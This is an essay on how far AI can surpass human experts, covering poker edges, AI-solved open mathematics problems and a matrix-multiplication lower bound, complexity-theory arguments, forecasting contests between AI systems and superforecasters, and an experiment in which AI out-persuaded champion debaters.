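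Over 160,000 hands of poker, the program's edge comes to 8,000 big blinds, or $80,000 at a table where the big blind is $10. Someone who watched only a few evenings of play could easily conclude that the program was no better than the professionals.

When headroom is low, however, playing more hands won't reveal a large lead, because none exists. If you choose rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, no opponent can do better than break even against you on average. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, comes close to this. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy for it that no opponent can beat by more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. If results have a standard deviation of 5 big blinds a hand, it would take 100 million hands for an edge that small to reach two standard errors. At 200 hands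 an hour and 12 hours a day, that is more than a century of play.

When experts and machines get similar scores at a task with a lot of luck, the scores alone don't show whether there is little room to do better than the experts or the test was too short to reveal a difference. A longer test helps, as does dealing both sides the same cards in card games.

### Hundreds of open problems

In mathematics, there is no need to average results over many attempts to rule out luck, because one correct proof settles a problem for good. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step, can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone having to understand it.

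On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. The list includes 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the other proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's best public service, which is very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth.

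The model got these 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't released data on the problems its agents failed to solve, so it is hard to tell whether the other 3,600 are beyond the model or just needed more than a few hours. Some may be impossible to prove or refute from the usual axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that such statements exist for any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic.

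Part of the model's success came from using human ideas in new places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he was stunned to see a trick from his own work turn up in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Like the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, the idea was already in print, but using it required knowledge of both fields.

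Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising combination of two ideas and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Lean version of the proof has 17 million lines of code. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, quotes a joint statement in which the organisations behind Lean and its library of proofs say they have "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

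Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the sign to watch for. The proof therefore avoids an objection to the earlier results, that an AI could make headlines by solving whichever of thousands of open problems happened to be easy for a machine. A week before the proof, forecasters still did not expect it until 2035.

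In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) tried to measure AI's overall progress on open problems in mathematics. To avoid picking problems after the fact, djbinder ranked them by how often papers mention them, then checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Those 34 years contain 68 half-years, so the rate rose more than 68-fold.

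How often papers mention a problem measures its fame, not necessarily its difficulty. But mathematicians have worked longest on the famous problems, so few of them can have been easy for people. The AI also did more than search for counterexamples, which a fast computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

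The rate of solving problems depends on both the number and the quality of attempts, so "68 times" doesn't measure how well the model reasons. Still, many copies of a mathematician who couldn't solve a problem in a lifetime might not solve it either. David Harvey, who studies fast arithmetic at the University of New South Wales, thinks a machine now does the part of research that involves solving hard problems "far better than any human" (Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*). This may not be true of other parts of research. *Slopocalypse*, a sceptical post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, argues that solved problems are only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is new understanding.

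### Limits that come with a proof

Some of the new theorems are about limits. The best example concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third and makes up much of the work AI chips do.

The textbook method for multiplying two grids of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, needs about n³ multiplications, so doubling n makes the work 8 times as large. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for which doubling n makes the work only 7 times as large, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Others lowered it to about 2.37 over the next five decades. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected that someone would eventually reach 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions on whether this would happen as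 ultimately depending on a sense of how the world should be.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower one. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof works by contradiction. It begins with networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. A method with a lower exponent would make it possible to shrink these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Since no such method exists, even a mind far greater than ours couldn't find one.

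For grids with a million rows and columns, the step from the previous record of 2.37117 to 2.25 reduces the work by a factor of

1,000,000^(2.37117 − 2.25) ≈ 5.3,

if we ignore constant factors. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it by a further factor of 32. Many experts thought that this gain was waiting for someone clever enough, and it wasn't there.

Ignoring constant factors is a big simplification. Under the theorem, a method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For grids with four rows and columns, that is 12, while the best method that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found in 2025 uses 48. Other theorems give higher minimums for such small grids, but these are still below 48. For large grids, the methods with the lowest exponents have so much overhead that nobody uses them, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

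The theorem also covers only methods that combine the numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), nobody has proved the same limit for circuits that work directly on ones and zeros, though most experts probably expect it to hold. A program that needs only an approximate product, or whose grids are mostly zeros, may not need the full calculation.

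Experts had also made the opposite mistake of setting the ceiling too low. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n × log(n) steps, and most people in the field believed that this was the best possible. One of OpenAI's October papers gives a method that needs fewer steps. Harvey remarks that, unlike this result, most of the other astonishing ones in the collection had at least been expected to be true.

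Beating a supposed limit may not have much practical use, however. OpenAI's October results also include a faster way to do the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as n × log(n)^0.9999999999999, compared with n × log(n) for the usual method. If we take that exponent literally, the new method would halve the running time only when log(n) had about three trillion digits. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects the ideas behind them to matter more, once people or machines apply them elsewhere.

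The proof about matrices surprised Aaronson even more. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that he had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. Before November, the experts were wrong about both where the ceiling was and how soon anyone could prove it. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about ceilings in fields where nothing can be proved.

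### Does exponential difficulty hold AI back?

Matrix multiplication is an easy problem by the standards of computational complexity, the study of how fast the work grows as problems get larger. For many other problems, the worst-case work seems to grow exponentially. Some people conclude from this that much more intelligence would bring only slightly better results.

If a chess program examines every continuation, a millionfold increase in computing lets it look only about four moves further ahead. Good pruning can raise this to about eight. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip all the other replies, and in the best case this reduces the 35 or so options in each position to about √35, or 6.

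The technology writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that designs better AI. He argued that if it takes four times as much work to design a mind twice as intelligent, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design one about 70% as intelligent as itself. (The new AI would be the square root of 2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team.) Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them will never need to fear for their jobs.

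In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern breaks this kind of argument into steps and thinks every one is doubtful or false. The steps are that most problems that matter are exponentially hard, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, that doing so brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards add up to little in the long run.

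The proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, which people rarely need. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through many towns faces the travelling salesman problem, which is famously hard. But researchers have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 stops. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Removing that last fraction of a per cent could take an enormous amount of computing, and hardly any customer would notice the difference.

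People can often change the problem as well. A warehouse robot that isn't good at finding its way can follow lines on the floor.

Gwern points out that chess and Go are exponentially hard in the way Myhrvold has in mind, and machines have long been better than people at both. Modern chess engines ignore most moves because they look unpromising, so searching one move deeper may only double the work. At that rate, a millionfold increase in computing would let an engine search about twenty moves deeper. Engine testers have often found that doubling the speed adds around 50 Elo points, though less at the highest levels. Twenty doublings at 50 points each would add a thousand points, so machines can have an overwhelming lead even when the work grows exponentially.

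Small differences in ability can also make a big difference to who wins. Gwern calculates that Komodo, with its 2016 rating of 3,358, would have an expected score of 0.94 against Carlsen at his peak. Treating that as the chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. (Some of the 0.94 would come from draws, but that hardly changes the conclusion.)

Gwern replies to Naam that an AI can always "design" a mind 100% as intelligent as itself by making a copy, and that it isn't limited to a fixed amount of computing. Brains also seem to have shown diminishing returns. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and probably isn't 113 times as intelligent on any sensible scale, yet people can do things cats can't, such as travel to the Moon.

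Most of these replies refute the claim that complexity must keep AI's lead small, but they show less than Gwern's title suggests. They don't show how large the lead will be on any particular task, and Gwern agrees that this would take a much more detailed analysis. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that we can learn anything practical about the limits of AI or people from complexity theory. Pebblebed, an investment firm, argues nearly the opposite in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. It says hardness is a better guide than intelligence to what AI will be able to do, because computer scientists can define hardness and nobody can define intelligence.

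A complexity theorist who posts on Reddit as lazygraduatestudent takes a position in between. Many problems are hard in practice, and theory gives us reason to expect this. Examples include predicting a chaotic system and working out who would win a game of Go from a randomly chosen position. Such a position could look nothing like those that arise in real games, so the shortcuts an engine has learned from real positions may be little use.

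Encryption is a practical example, because its designers try to make every case hard. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need hundreds of times the age of the universe. Unless the cipher has a flaw, being cleverer doesn't make the guessing much quicker. But Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without solving the mathematical problem, by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, exploiting errors in common software and getting keys by subpoena.

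## Are the best human forecasters already near the limit for world events?

Nobody can calculate how predictable an election or a war is, so we can only look at how well people and machines have predicted such events so far. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They think such forecasters are already close to the smallest error that chance allows.

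Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI equals the best human forecasters, and perhaps that it is slightly ahead, since they leave open how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. Only a large lead would clearly refute their view. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI had caught up on short-range questions and some evidence that it had moved slightly ahead. Nobody had shown that it was far ahead, or that it never could be.

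### What broken records show

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think that the limit is at the human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting systematically around 1985 and eventually identified a small group, the superforecasters, who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone looking for the limit would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters working without software in 2020. Each estimate would have been too low. The project adds that humans did not evolve to get the lowest possible Brier score.

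Some of these improvements were large. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

But a long series of broken records doesn't show how much room is left. Runners have broken the men's 100-metre record many times, yet between 1912 and 2009 it fell only from 10.6 to 9.58 seconds, less than 10%. A cheetah, though, runs more than twice as fast as any person, and a car is faster still. The limit for human runners is a poor guide to the limit for something built differently, and the same may be true of forecasters. The AI Futures Project itself says that the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much", and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

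### A race against the forecasts of July 2024

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions are dataset questions, which a computer generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events. These more often concern one-off events, such as whether a particular law will pass, so they should depend more on judgment and less on looking up what usually happens.

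AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and has several models make forecasts, which another model reviews. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

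Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did one anonymous entry. No AI had done this before. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the overall results as closer to a tie than a win for AI, because the margins of error overlap so much.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks even claiming a tie goes too far. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while developers have kept improving their AI systems. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench is therefore an easier test for AI than Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams.

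The newer systems also haven't answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered, as Warren Hatch, the company's chief executive, notes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company adds that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do.

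ForecastBench tries to adjust for the difficulty of market questions by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated these figures. On the 57 of their market questions that now have answers, the 39 superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so they beat the price by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.0220 on its own, later questions. The first AI lead over superforecasters on market questions is therefore only 0.0047 Brier points. This comparison is fair only if the price was as easy to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices have become more accurate as betting has grown, it understates the AI's lead.

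One earlier test avoids the problem of different questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) gave a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater the same questions the superforecasters had answered. They also tested it on harder questions from busier betting markets. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | 498 ForecastBench questions | 76 of these, from markets | 1,610 questions from busy markets |
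|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.1451 | 0.1035 | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.0740 | – |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
| Market price | – | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |

The AI forecast as well as the superforecasters, and both did much better than the public. This test is weaker evidence because Alur and colleagues ran it after many of the events had happened. They tried to hide later news from the system, but estimate that about 1.65% of its search results still contained some. In a small trial on events that hadn't happened yet, the system's forecasts were about as good as market prices.

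The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This would provide more recent human forecasts, but Good Judgment expects little from it if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast only once. Good Judgment wants a continuing contest in which humans and AI systems can update their forecasts, on questions chosen by people who have decisions to make. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to take part, but says none has accepted.

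### Same questions, same week

Metaculus already runs a contest in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. The human team is ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, who can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The AI team is the ten bots (automated forecasters) that did best on a separate set of questions, so Metaculus doesn't pick them with hindsight. Neither team can see the other's forecasts.

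Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* give the scoring rule. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability).

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into roughly the chance the bots gave to the actual outcome in a case where the Pros gave it 50%.

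| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when Pros say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The bots caught up with the Pros within a year. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, but only for general-purpose models with a standard set of instructions, and programs built specially for forecasting caught up sooner.

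The summer result doesn't show that the Pros and the bots are exactly equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the Pros forecast 50%, the bots' true level could be anything from 47% to 53%. Individually, the Pros did better than the bots. Four of them beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

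Hatch objects that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters, who must answer at least 100 questions on the company's site to be considered. He doesn't say how much better his forecasters are. But the Pros work as a team, so this contest is closer than ForecastBench to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Human forecasters also increasingly use AI for research, which makes them harder to beat and a tie between people and AI harder to interpret.

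### Three of the top five places

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting contest is open to people and bots, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that, over four months, hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat bots from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

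The result surprised forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July, reports that Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer.

A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect. Halfway through the summer, only two people from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and a bot that had done well in the spring had dropped to 40th. Luck can easily decide who comes first, but it is less likely to put three AIs in the top five, unless bots made up a large share of the serious entrants. Even so, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

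Rankings in such contests can also mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on an ordinary Claude model came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. In Telling the Future (2026), he calls the recent tournaments "exhibition results" but says that AI is now close to human performance. He used to think that AI's lack of life experience would limit it, but he now suspects that people often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take them too long. An AI can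 do a week of his research in half an hour. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board.

This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because an AI can draw on facts that the best human forecasters don't have. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system paywalled data that ordinary models can't easily reach. De Neufville also lists faults in AI systems that look fairly easy to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages. An AI that ties with the Pros despite such faults probably hasn't reached its own limit.

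AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. Some developers have made large trading profits with AI forecasts, but those profits depend on speed and the number of bets as well as on accuracy.

### Repeating the market price

Another objection is that ForecastBench entrants can do fairly well on a market question by repeating the recent market price included in its instructions. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

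Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. With so many entries, a few should seem to beat the price by luck, and after correcting for this, none clearly beat it. The test is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the instructions. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also failed to beat the older price.

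ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On its scale, always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would earn 70.9. They seem to add almost no information beyond the price, and their adjustments make it slightly less accurate.

This objection is serious for most of the entries but weak for the best ones. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price convincingly, and the superforecasters had seen the price too. One explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed about right. The Bridgewater system did well even when Alur and colleagues hid the prices on 76 market questions. It scored 0.085, compared with 0.096 for the price itself (lower is better), and improved to 0.075 when it was given the price.

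Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The newspaper's AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, market prices implied a chance of a cut in the low 90s and the AI's estimate dipped below 90%, while the superforecasters said 100%. The bank cut rates. This one success is weak evidence. If the true chance was 92%, someone who said 100% would look better than the market 92 times out of 100 and be badly wrong the other eight. The company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, which would be much stronger evidence.

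### Questions that contests rarely ask

Most contests ask about events a few weeks or months away, because people don't want to wait decades for results. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over AI in forecasting events years away, but there is hardly any evidence either way. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts, and all its forecasters were human.

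Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election, are another weak point for AI. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions and sometimes seemed to misunderstand them. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think that AI is still behind the top superforecasters.

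Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not help someone decide what to do. A bad economy might cause the Democrats to win and then continue, so their victory would be correlated with a bad economy without causing it. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, to test whether AI can distinguish correlation from causation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real election.

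The failures on conditional questions can probably be reduced, since they come partly from misunderstanding the question. But they limit what we can infer from the tie on short-range questions. Someone choosing between policies may still do better to ask people.

### Does sport show that little room is left?

None of these contests measures the limit itself. The best-known evidence that it is low comes from a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, who compared betting markets with very simple statistical models. The American football model used only which team was at home and how many games each team had won. The film model used the number of cinemas showing the film and how often people had searched for it online. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already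 be close to the best possible, with chance accounting for most of the remaining error.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that these percentages look small partly because of what they are compared with. For someone who knows only which team is at home, learning how good the two teams are reduces the error by 0.8 percentage points, and switching to the market price reduces it by another 0.4. The second gain is half the size of the first, which is respectable.

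He also argues that sport is a special case, because its organisers work hard to keep it unpredictable so that people will watch. Leagues limit what teams can spend on players and let the weakest teams choose new players first. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) reports that both AI systems and members of the public predicted results at the 2026 football World Cup less accurately than the betting odds, though the AIs came closer.

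Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of their data. In those games, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model based on past wins, so the market's advantage was still only about 4%. This weakens Alexander's reply somewhat, but even a game between a good football team and a bad one is much harder to call than many political questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

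The scores reflect this. In the football study, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score for always saying 50%, while on Metaculus the Pros' score was about 0.13 better. Alexander rightly takes this as proof that the limit in sport doesn't carry over to world events, but it doesn't show that the Pros could be beaten by much. If anything, they have less error left to remove than the football markets, about 0.12 compared with 0.21.

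### How much of the error is chance?

As with the bent coin, we can divide a forecaster's Brier score into the randomness of the events and the forecaster's error about the odds. The superforecasters scored 0.111 on ForecastBench. If their probabilities were typically 10 percentage points away from the true chances, their error would account for 0.1² = 0.01 of this, and a perfect reasoner with the same information would score 0.101. If they were typically 20 points off, their error would account for 0.04, and the perfect reasoner would score 0.071. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because we can see whether an event happened but not how likely it was.

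Good calibration doesn't show that forecasters are near the limit either. In the spring tournament on Metaculus, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. Someone who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score would have been 0.22, about twice as bad as the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench.

Elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example, involve both chance and missing facts. On the day before a vote, most people already know how they will vote, so much of the uncertainty comes from not being able to ask them all, and better information could remove it. But in 2000 a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency, and Al Gore probably lost more votes than that because of the confusing layout of one county's ballot papers. A forecaster could hardly have foreseen that layout a year earlier.

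The best forecasters have made avoidable mistakes in at least one subject, AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. One such miss could be bad luck, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts still attribute this to bad luck, because all the questions depend on the same trend. It could also be a fault in the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts only slightly. People who extended the trend did better with the same public facts, which suggests that much of the error was avoidable.

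### Three guesses at the ceiling

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to estimate how good a forecaster could possibly be. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and perfect foresight 100. Samotsvety, probably the best forecasting team in the world, scores between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses at how far the best possible AI could surpass people.

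For his lowest estimate, a score of 56, he assumes this AI would beat the best people by as much as the markets beat the simple models in the 2010 study. For his middle estimate, he assumes it would beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals. If Samotsvety scores 50, it leads the professionals by 15 points, and another 15 points gives 65.

For his highest estimate, he uses the 2.4-pawn head start that chess engines can give top players, and rounds it up to 3. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If the best human forecasters fall short of perfection by about three times the gap between Samotsvety and other professional forecasters, the ceiling is about 85.

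To show what these scores mean, he imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. On average, the best possible AI would have given it a 54% chance on the lowest estimate, 56% on the middle one and 62% on the highest.

These improvements look tiny, but the averages hide how often the AI would disagree with the market. Take many events that the market puts at 50%, and suppose the AI can sort them into two equal groups. It gives those in one group a chance of 50% + d and those in the other 50% − d, and it is right about both. Among the events that happen, a share of 0.5 + d come from the likelier group, so the AI's average forecast for them is

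(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d².

For this to equal 0.54, d must be about 0.14, so the AI's forecast would be 64% or 36% where the market's is 50%. For an average of 56%, the AI's forecast would be 67% or 33%, and for 62%, about 74% or 26%. Someone deciding whether to build a factory would care a great deal about the difference between 36% and 64%. The AI would also improve on the market's Brier score of 0.25, scoring 0.25 − d², which is 0.23 on the lowest estimate and 0.19 on the highest.

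The estimates are shaky because they depend on the figure of 50 for Samotsvety, which comes from the team's own account of its record. Alexander calls that account something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. At 40, the team's lead over other professionals would be 5 points instead of 15. The middle estimate would fall from 65 to 45, and the chess estimate from about 85 to between 50 and 55. Both would then be below 56, which was supposed to be the lowest estimate.

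The assumptions behind these estimates are also doubtful. There is no reason why the room for improvement in forecasting should match that in chess, where nothing is hidden or left to chance. The lowest estimate relies on sport and films, although Alexander argues that sport is unusually hard to predict. All three assume that one more improvement as large as some past one is possible, and that progress then stops. Alexander acknowledges this, and says the true figure could be quite different if AI turns out much better or worse than past advances. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

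The estimates also apply only to questions on which the market is completely unsure. According to Dominus, about half the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecaster who says 3% scores 0.029 on average, and even perfect foresight would improve the score by only that much. An AI could therefore be far ahead on the uncertain questions and still have only a small lead across all questions.

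### Looking for the ceiling by mixing forecasts

Alexander expects the next year or two to settle the matter. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor will probably be right about other skills too, at least for a while. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the tie between spring and summer 2026 is the start of such a plateau. A real plateau could also have other causes. For example, bots that rely heavily on market prices might stay near the market's accuracy even if much better forecasts were possible.

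Mixing forecasts is a more direct test. If a forecast already makes the best possible use of all the available information, mixing it with another based on the same information can't improve it on average. In the test on busy markets by Alur and colleagues, the price clearly beat their system, scoring 0.1106 against 0.1258 (lower is better), yet a mixture of the two beat the price alone. So even in busy markets, with real money at stake, the price didn't reflect something that the weaker system's forecasts did.

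This shows that forecasts could have been more accurate than the market's in 2025, though not by how much. If combining forecasts from the best bots, the best human teams and the market stopped improving accuracy, that would suggest they were close to the limit. But it wouldn't prove it, since they might all be making the same mistake, as forecasters of AI progress seem to have done for years.

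## How much better than people can AI become at persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in two fields, forecasting and persuasion. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2023 post that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

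The condition about self-interest makes the prediction much harder to refute. Someone who tells a researcher they have changed their mind about a tax loses nothing, while someone who might lose their savings has a much better reason to resist persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so their donations are little evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

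An experiment on political opinions can therefore refute the broader claim that trained people already persuade about as well as anyone could, but not the prediction based on that claim.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the broader claim in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far their opinions moved compared with those of people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

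| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead to about 4 points. The best individual, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points.

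The AI moved people's opinions roughly 1.5 times as far as champion debaters did. This is good evidence against the broader claim, at least for text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might a friend or a family doctor.

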